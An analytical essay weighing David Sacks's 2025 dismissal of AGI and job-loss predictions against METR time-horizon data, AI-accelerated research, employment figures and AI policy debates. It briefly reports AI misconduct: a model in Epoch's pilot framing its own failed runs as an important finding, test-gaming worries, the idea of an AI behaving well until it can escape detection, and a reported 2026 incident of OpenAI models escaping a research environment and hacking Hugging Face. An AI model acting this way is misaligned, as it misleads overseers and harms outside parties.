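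The calculation assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. More than half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in the easier range. Excluding doublings in that range would leave 3.7 in the step to GPT-4 and only 2.2 in the step to GPT-5, which would be a real slowdown. This is a better argument for a slowdown than any in the headlines, but the calculation is rough because Fithian's tasks are not the ones behind the old GPT-3 estimate.

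METR's later estimates suggest faster progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives revised time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. That is about 5.5 doublings in the 29 months between their releases, or one every 5.3 months.

GPT-5 did not match every predicted trend, either. Replying to tdo, another LessWrong user pointed out that on one of *AI 2027*'s graphs the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. He instead found no very large jumps and a doubling time of around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had therefore sped up, but less than some pessimists had thought possible, and Sacks could fairly have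 cited this against them.

METR itself gave a reason not to take the horizons at face value. In August 2025 it reported that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of poor formatting, missing tests or generally low quality. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found that the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review. A programmer who has to tidy up the code saves much less time than the test score implies.

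This finding lowers the estimate of what the models could do, but it does not necessarily change the trend. If a reviewer would have rejected the same share of code from every model, the true horizons would all be shorter but would still double at the same rate. The trend would be misleading if companies had trained their models to pass tests while increasingly neglecting other aspects of code quality.

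### After GPT-5

The measure soon became harder to use as tasks got longer. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. That month Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who then joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. But the margin of error on METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of METR's tasks. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable.

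METR therefore added longer and harder tasks. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's original guess and about twelve times GPT-5's horizon as METR first measured it, though the tasks are different. Growth had sped up again since Greenblatt's estimate of a 135-day doubling time.

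The growth rate is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were consistently too high or too low. The rate could also be wrong if METR timed better programmers on the harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an average programmer. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

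Fithian's objection is also weaker here. Horizons of several hours are well beyond the range he identified as easy, so the doublings since GPT-5 count as hard by his standard, yet they have come faster.

It is unclear how far the gains extend beyond programming. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which lets companies train models by rewarding correct answers. METR's November tasks included some that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a normal part of AI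 research, so this weakness matters for whether AI can take over that research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In August 2025 Sacks had good reason to doubt that AI was improving itself. METR had found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, even though the programmers thought they were working faster. By the following February, METR (2026) thought newer models probably did speed programmers up, but it no longer considered its method of measuring this reliable.

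The companies have since published their own evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said its agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but expected overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written, because research has many other bottlenecks.

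A follow-up in November was less favorable about what the agents could do alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on models in training but failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks involved in running finished models. Agents that need supervision can still be useful, and some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on them.

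The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. For eleven weeks that autumn, METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Its main measurement, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

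The figure for all developers' models together was only 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that its figures for Anthropic's older models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. The conclusion also depends on whether one counts Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

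Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the claim that matters most here. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its judgement easier to trust, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

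Doubling overall progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve because companies find better methods and because they use more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes half. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, better methods have to come three times as fast to double the total, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. But finding methods takes experiments as well as researchers. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal importance:

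rate of finding methods = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

To triple the result with the same computing power, researchers must do nine times as much work. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12. The two figures are close, but METR's trial with programmers showed how badly people can misjudge such speed-ups, and Cotra stresses that hers is very uncertain.

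Anthropic has had trouble deciding how to describe AI's effect on the speed of its research. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company wrote in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

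In early November Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in its amended securities filing that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts either an observed or an expected speed-up. The announcement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it was a forecast by a company that was about to sell shares. Cotra, however, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

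Google DeepMind reported no comparable speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) described the laboratory's October findings that AI wrote most of its production code, that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

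These statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was using the term for any AI that helps build its successors, which is looser than Good's loop of ever better designers. And if new ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace, so AI could be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. It is also possible that Google DeepMind is behind Anthropic in using AI for research, or that its leaders had changed their minds since October.

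Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a broader case against the forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with records of AI at work inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation, because METR's measurements reached only 27 hours even at 50% reliability. Naam acknowledges that some real tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, whose records he lacked, may be far ahead. But nobody can hand a day's work to a system that is reliable for only 12 minutes, so the internal records are a serious reason to doubt that AI is close to doing research alone.

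### Acceleration and a fast takeoff

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, the result is not a fast takeoff, in which each doubling would have to come sooner than the last. Horizons grow about 3.3 times in a year if they double every seven months, and about ten times if they double every 3.6 months. That is a large change for anyone who has to plan around it, but the faster rate could continue for years without accelerating.

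If the doubling time kept shrinking by even a small percentage, there would be a limit on the total time needed for any number of doublings. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each one after that took 10% less time than the last, the limit would be 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months. If each took 20% less, it would be 18 months. Physical constraints would stop any real process before then, but the calculation shows why Cotra thinks that a simple extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation does not apply if the doubling time shrinks once and then settles.

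One year of faster progress is not enough to distinguish between these cases. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's own argument gives a reason for caution, because a company can hire people only at a limited rate, so as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to sustain the doubled pace.

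METR's baseline period ran until October 2025, so its findings are consistent with Sacks's view that no runaway had begun when he wrote in August. But he had treated the lack of a runaway as evidence that the pessimists' whole account was wrong, and the acceleration METR describes began within months. METR's estimates can also be compared with *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. On Cotra's assumptions, METR's central estimate means that Anthropic's software was progressing 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which would put the company ahead of that scenario. METR's low estimate of 1.3 would mean a factor of only about 1.5, which would put the company behind it.

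## Human direction of AI and the forecast about jobs

Few people would lose their jobs because of faster AI research if every model still needed someone to direct it and check its work. Sacks argued roughly this in the last of his five points. He wrote that AI models were "at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed heavy prompting and repeated checking, so predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

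Sacks based his forecast about workers on what models could do in August 2025. He assumed, without saying so, that models would continue to need as much human help. Even if they did, employers might need fewer people to provide it.

### What models could do in August 2025

Sacks described the models of the time fairly well. METR reported that same month that AI agents' code often passed automatic tests but very rarely passed a person's review. A wider test, the Remote Labor Index, followed that autumn. It gives AI agents complete freelance projects with the client's original brief and compares their work with a human professional's. Scale AI, which helped run the test, reported that the best agent successfully completed only 2.5% of the projects, earning $1,720. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were not good enough for a paying client and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Some agents submitted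 truncated videos or empty folders.

Sacks's "at zero" is harder to defend, because an agent told to fix a program decides for itself which files to read, what to try first and when to stop. In doing so, it sets smaller goals that serve the one a person chose. If Sacks meant only the overall goal, he was right, but a person can set that goal in a sentence and leave the AI to work on it for hours.

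### Whether AI would go on needing help

Transformer's Shakeel Hashim replied that Sacks evidently does not believe AGI is possible. Sacks had not said so, but that is a natural reading of his argument. The job-loss predictions were about future years, so the weaknesses of 2025 models count against them only if those weaknesses last. Writing instructions and checking drafts are intellectual work, which an AGI could do. So anyone who is sure that people will always have to do both must also think that AGI will never arrive.

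Sacks may have meant only that AGI was a long way off, since he had warned that the situation could change. If so, he could justifiably say that jobs were safe for now, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the predictions were overhyped. Mantas Mazeika, the lead researcher on the Remote Labor Index, was more careful, telling Tech Brew (2025) that agents could not automate people's jobs, but that "things could look very different in five years".

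In late 2026, Epoch AI used its own staff's work to test whether models still needed supervision. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. The researchers graded the results against a list of things they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

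The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements. The researchers would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which a manager who read only the conclusion could easily have believed.

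Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its staff standard on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. This counts against Sacks's argument from clustering, because models with similar test scores differed in how well they did the work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer could not simply ask them to check the work too.

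So Sacks's description still fitted this kind of work fifteen months later. But 11 tasks from one research group are a small sample, and the graders were judging AI systems that might take over their own jobs. The choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI cannot do. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, which would be unexpected if the division of labour were permanent.

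Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He adds that most jobs also involve other things, such as dealing with people and the physical world. By his definition, AGI could arrive and leave many jobs in place, so Sacks was wrong to treat the predictions about AGI and job loss as equally overhyped.

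### Why supervision does not guarantee a job

Sacks also endorsed the "truism" that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI better than they do, not to AI itself. The distinction is little comfort to the person who loses the job. If one lawyer with an AI model can do the work of three, the firm may keep only one, even though someone still has to check every contract.

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose the price of a piece of work falls in line with the human time it takes. Then:

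jobs after ÷ jobs before = s^(1 − e)

Here s is the share of the original working time that people still spend, and e is how strongly customers respond to a lower price (at e = 1, they buy enough extra to keep their total spending the same). If a contract used to take ten hours and now takes four hours of prompting and checking, s is 0.4. Employment then falls by 37% if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1, and rises by 58% if e is 1.5. People supervise the AI in all three cases. Sacks would have needed evidence about demand to conclude that jobs were safe, and he gave none.

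### Fortune's layoff figures

Lichtenberg answered Sacks in Fortune on 11 August 2025 with evidence that AI might already be disrupting the job market. He cited Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that counts the job cuts American employers announce. He wrote that layoffs had jumped by 140% in July and that nearly half were connected to AI and "technological updates".

Announced job cuts did jump in July, but the share attributed to AI and other technology was wrong. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Summer Lull Ends* (2025) reports 62,075 cuts for July, against 25,885 a year earlier. It attributes 10,375 cuts to AI and 20,219 to technological updates, but those figures cover January to July, when employers announced 806,383 cuts. Together they account for 3.8% of the seven-month total, and AI alone accounts for 1.3%. Dividing their sum by July's total instead would give 49%.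 Employers attributed 36% of the cuts from January to July to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme.

AI mattered more in July itself. Andrew Challenger, a senior vice president at the firm, said employers had cited it for over 10,000 cuts that month, about a sixth of the total and nearly all of the year's AI cuts so far. The 140% increase looks less alarming over a longer period. July cuts averaged 23,584 from 2021 to 2024 but 60,398 over the past decade, almost as many as in July 2025.

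Fortune has corrected the same mistake in an article from four days earlier, *Stunning new data reveals 140% layoff spike in July* (Lichtenberg, 2025), but not in its reply to Sacks. (Fortune had used generative AI to help draft the earlier article and an editor had checked it. The correction leaves open where the mistake came from.)

### Total employment in 2026

Employers blamed AI for many more layoffs in 2026, but total layoffs fell. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), AI was the leading stated reason for job cuts in July for the fifth month in a row, but employers announced only 33,429 cuts in total, 46% fewer than in July 2025. Cuts attributed to AI peaked in May at 38,579, around 40% of that month's total, and fell to 1,265 by October.

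The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that this count misses jobs lost when companies freeze hiring or let teams shrink as people leave, because those companies announce no layoffs. The count could also include some layoffs that AI didn't cause, since blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming weak sales. Using a model that does not rely on companies' explanations, Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

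The national figures are weak, but they show no sign of mass job loss. Lichtenberg reports that American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000. AI may not be the cause, since employers attributed more of the year's job cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI. AI has also created jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, though much of that work will end when the buildings are finished.

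Sacks had told an audience that he did not expect a "giant wave of unemployment", Quartz reported in *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a 'giant wave of unemployment'*. No such wave had come by December 2026, so he has been right so far about total employment. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) reported in June that several AI executives had softened their warnings about unemployment, although it also noted rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to sell shares to the public.

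AI may also have had little effect on jobs so far because most businesses had not yet had a chance to replace anyone with it. Only 25% of American business establishments used AI by late 2026. France's treasury, which reviewed the studies in June 2026, thinks researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because adoption is limited and the technology is new (DG Trésor, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*). Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms predicted a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

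Economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to cause job losses later. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically waited for recessions to make layoffs due to automation. If he is right, the lack of mass layoffs outside a recession is weak evidence about how AI will eventually affect jobs. His explanation also lets forecasters keep predicting layoffs that have not happened, but the next recession will test it.

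### Young workers

The evidence is worse for people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by "exposure", mainly using ratings of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or do. They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

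Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

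Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, so layoff counts would leave out most of it. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. By the same measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, before Sacks wrote his post, though the first version of the study appeared only in the month he posted.

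Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation needs, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, which presents Iscenko and Millet's (2026) critique of an earlier version of the study, attributes the gap to the sharp rise in interest rates rather than to AI. This is plausible, because a company that can no longer borrow cheaply often stops hiring beginners first. But interest rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gap kept widening long after they peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

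So "overhyped" fits young workers less well than the workforce as a whole, though how poorly it fits depends on which prediction is being judged. Anthropic's Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An 11% fall in three and a half years is far from half, even if AI caused all of it, but the trend is in the direction he predicted and his five-year window runs until 2030.

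### Jobs and catastrophic risk

Neither result is strong evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Employment depends on how quickly ordinary companies adopt AI and how much their customers want to buy. The pessimists are worried about the most capable systems, which an AI company can use in its own research while most offices have barely started using AI. Perfectly obedient AI could also put millions out of work without endangering anyone's life.

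The need for supervision is more relevant, because an AI will find it harder to do serious damage if a person checks its work before it takes effect. But the graders at Epoch were looking for cluttered charts and badly planned experiments, not for signs that a model was pursuing its own aims. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task once AI does it well enough. If Yudkowsky is right that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was sure of escaping detection, its good work would persuade people to stop checking.

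## What the post implied for AI policy

Sacks was helping to write American AI policy when he published the post, so many readers took his claim that the doom predictions were wrong as a defence of that policy, although the post did not name any law.

### Washington in the summer of 2025

On 1 July, shortly before Sacks's post, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have covered laws against discrimination in hiring and against explicit deepfakes made without consent, according to a CNN report republished by the television station KION. Academics, technology workers and campaigners had warned that it could let AI companies escape responsibility for harming people.

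The action plan that Sacks helped draft came out in July 2025, just over two weeks before his post. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and it prioritized exporting American chips, models and software to allies. It also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, so the administration did not treat those models as harmless.

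In his speech launching the plan, Trump called for federal rules that would override state rules. Transformer quotes an interview Dean Ball gave on leaving the White House, in which he said that Trump's idea "does not look like a moratorium". He also thought it would be "complete insanity" to shield companies from state laws and lawsuits just because they had published some technical documents. After the Senate vote, anyone who still wanted to limit state rules needed a more persuasive argument, and it was useful to be able to claim that the worst predictions had failed.

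Within days of Sacks's post, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The administration had blocked these sales in April. The H20 is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training AI models but is very good at running them. Members of both parties objected to the agreement. The Republican Don Bacon called it "not a good deal", and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi called it a "dangerous misuse of export controls".

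Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete that Trump's decision came shortly after Sacks's post, but the timing doesn't show that the post, or disappointment with GPT-5, influenced the decision. Nvidia had announced in mid-July, three weeks before the launch, that the government had promised to license the sales. Transformer also passed on reports that White House technology staff had not vetted the revenue-sharing deal. If a new view of AGI among those staff had led to the deal, they would presumably have seen it first.

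Sacks also argued for chip exports on grounds unrelated to GPT-5. He told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that the technologies with "the biggest ecosystems" win, because developers who build on a platform find it hard to leave. In his view, a country that buys American chips will keep using American software, so the United States should sell to it before China does. Mowshowitz replied that it matters who owns and uses the chips, not who makes them. Each could cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed investors in January. The Chinese authorities reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but the training went badly and the company returned to Nvidia's. The episode suggests that customers do get locked in, as Sacks said, but also that American chips help China's best developers compete.

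The case for selling chips to China depends heavily on how fast AI is expected to improve. If superintelligence is two years away, the computing power China has in those two years could decide who builds it first. If AI will improve gradually for decades, market share matters more and a few hundred thousand chips matter less. Doubting a fast takeoff therefore strengthens the case for selling the chips but doesn't settle it, since China could also use them for weapons or surveillance.

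### The Financial Times article

The Financial Times made this connection in its August article asking whether AI was "hitting a wall". In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the newspaper cited analysts who said AGI was "no longer considered a risk" and that Washington had turned to making American chips and models "rule the world". It also quoted a think-tank researcher who called the administration's efforts to help other countries adopt American AI a significant departure from earlier policy. The researcher thought the likely reason was "a different belief" about the chance of a "hard", or very fast, takeoff.

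The researcher's claim is more plausible than the analysts'. Trump's officials may well have doubted a fast takeoff from the beginning, which would help explain why their export policy differed from Biden's. The analysts described a change of focus after AGI stopped looking like a risk, but that doesn't fit the dates. Trump's order of January 2025 had already made "global AI dominance" the aim, and the administration had agreed in May to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates.

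Mowshowitz thought that officials who measured the AI race in market share had chosen their policy before the launch and were using GPT-5 as "the latest talking point", since "causation doesn't run backwards in time". But he also feared that the launch would give Washington a false impression of stalled progress and lead to "some very poor decisions". These views are compatible because a disappointing product can make earlier decisions harder to reverse and discourage people from preparing for AGI. Krishnan's announcement that imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong" was the sort of statement Mowshowitz had in mind.

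Shakeel Hashim was more worried about complacency, writing in Transformer that the launch's biggest effect might be to give "people like Sacks" a "false sense of security". He recalled that Altman, defending GPT-4's release before Congress in 2023, had said people and institutions need time to adjust to more capable AI. Releasing models gradually for this reason depends on each release giving the public a fair idea of how fast AI is improving. Hashim thought GPT-5 had left people with the wrong idea of that pace, which would make preparing for much more powerful systems seem less urgent.

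It is hard to tell how much complacency followed. Sacks had dismissed claims about AI job loss as "hyperbolic and unproven" about two months before the launch, so GPT-5 more likely confirmed his views than created them. In the week of Hashim's article, a technology trade association was urging California's governor to oppose SB 53, a bill on frontier AI, but he signed it the next month. Congress passed no comparable law, but it hadn't been about to pass one before GPT-5 either.

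### From "no fast takeoff" to "no frontier rules"

Even if Sacks was right that no fast takeoff was happening, the case against frontier rules also depends on the premise that a fast takeoff is the only good reason to have them. Sacks didn't defend this premise in the post or on his podcast later that August, when he argued for "a more normal logic" in policy.

The most sensible version of the argument is that if AI improves gradually, lawmakers can wait to see which harms appear and then write rules that fit them. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 could easily fail to cover the agents of 2026, while burdening products that turned out to be safe. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that Sacks made a similar point in an interview after he left his White House post. "We're open to evidence," he said, but he opposed acting in a "knee-jerk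 way".

Waiting works only if lawmakers can act in time. Suppose a law takes three years to go from first draft to enforcement. If time horizons double every seven months, as they did before 2025, they will be about 35 times as long by then. If they double every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they will be about 1,000 times as long. Extrapolating the trend that far is risky, but AI can progress quickly compared with legislation even without a fast takeoff.

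Many proposed rules also deal with dangers largely unrelated to takeoff. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the measures that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to Congress on 30 November 2026. Their purposes, and how much each depends on rapid self-improvement, are roughly as follows.

| Proposed measure | What it could prevent | Does it need a fast takeoff to be useful? |
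|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and independent audits | Companies overlooking or hiding dangers | No |
| Government power to block a release | Criminals or hostile states using a dangerous model | No |
| Evaluators working inside AI companies | Accidents with models that outsiders cannot see | No, but a takeoff would make it more useful |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | AI research moving too fast for people to check | Mostly |

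Only the waiting period depends heavily on the theory that Sacks rejected. Someone who agreed with his whole post could still support the other three, or oppose them for reasons unrelated to takeoff.

Misuse is the clearest example of a risk that could arise even if a dozen companies were equally advanced. In Obsolete, Lovely notes that removing the safety features from an open-weight model is trivial. OpenAI tested whether the open-weight models it released in August 2025 could help someone make a biological weapon, and concluded that they might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models. Lovely worries that a series of marginal increases could eventually produce a model that can guide someone through every step of starting a pandemic. Nobody could then withdraw it, because people would already have copies.

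People can also lose control of an AI without any company racing ahead. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was in close competition at the time and had no superintelligence. It paused some of its training for two weeks and restricted its models' internet access further. The incident was the kind of failure that supporters of outside checks had been warning about, and OpenAI chose for itself how much to change. Sacks could answer that nobody died and that the company fixed the problem without a new law.

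Some researchers think close competition makes such failures more likely. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure on the leading AI companies could cause "a race to the bottom on safety". A company two weeks ahead of its rival would lose its lead if it delayed a release for another month of testing, while a company two years ahead would not. Felstead does not measure this risk, and competition can also reward safety if customers avoid unreliable products. Even so, the clustering that Sacks found reassuring could be a reason for common rules, since a company loses less by testing carefully if its rivals have to do the same.

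The pessimists' own proposals don't depend on a single leader either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, propose that countries agree to halt dangerous advances. They warn of a superintelligence with the wrong goals, instability between countries, and misuse, and their argument is the same whether one company builds superintelligence or five do. Their worst case does require superintelligence, so a reader who thinks it is impossible can dismiss that part.

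### Sacks's case against the rules

Sacks has better arguments against frontier rules than the absence of a takeoff. One is that rules protect big companies from competition. He calls this "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. In his reply to Amodei, which VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that the proposals create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He said this would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses were adopting.

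If testing and paperwork cost $5 million per model, the expense would be negligible for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026. A startup with annual revenue of $10 million would spend half of it on one model. The startup might close or sell itself to a larger company, and the market would become more concentrated, which Sacks had feared in his original post.

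Amodei answered that this depends on the rule. According to Kahn, he said Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down the leading companies while helping smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn agreed that large firms find it easier to comply, but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because training a frontier model costs so much more than opening a restaurant that few companies can enter the market even without rules.

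Exemptions also leave a problem that neither side has solved. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Exempting everyone who customises such a model would meet Sacks's objection but leave this danger unaddressed. Covering them all would regulate thousands of harmless business tools. A rule could apply only to the company that first publishes a powerful model, but American regulators have no direct power over a developer in Beijing.

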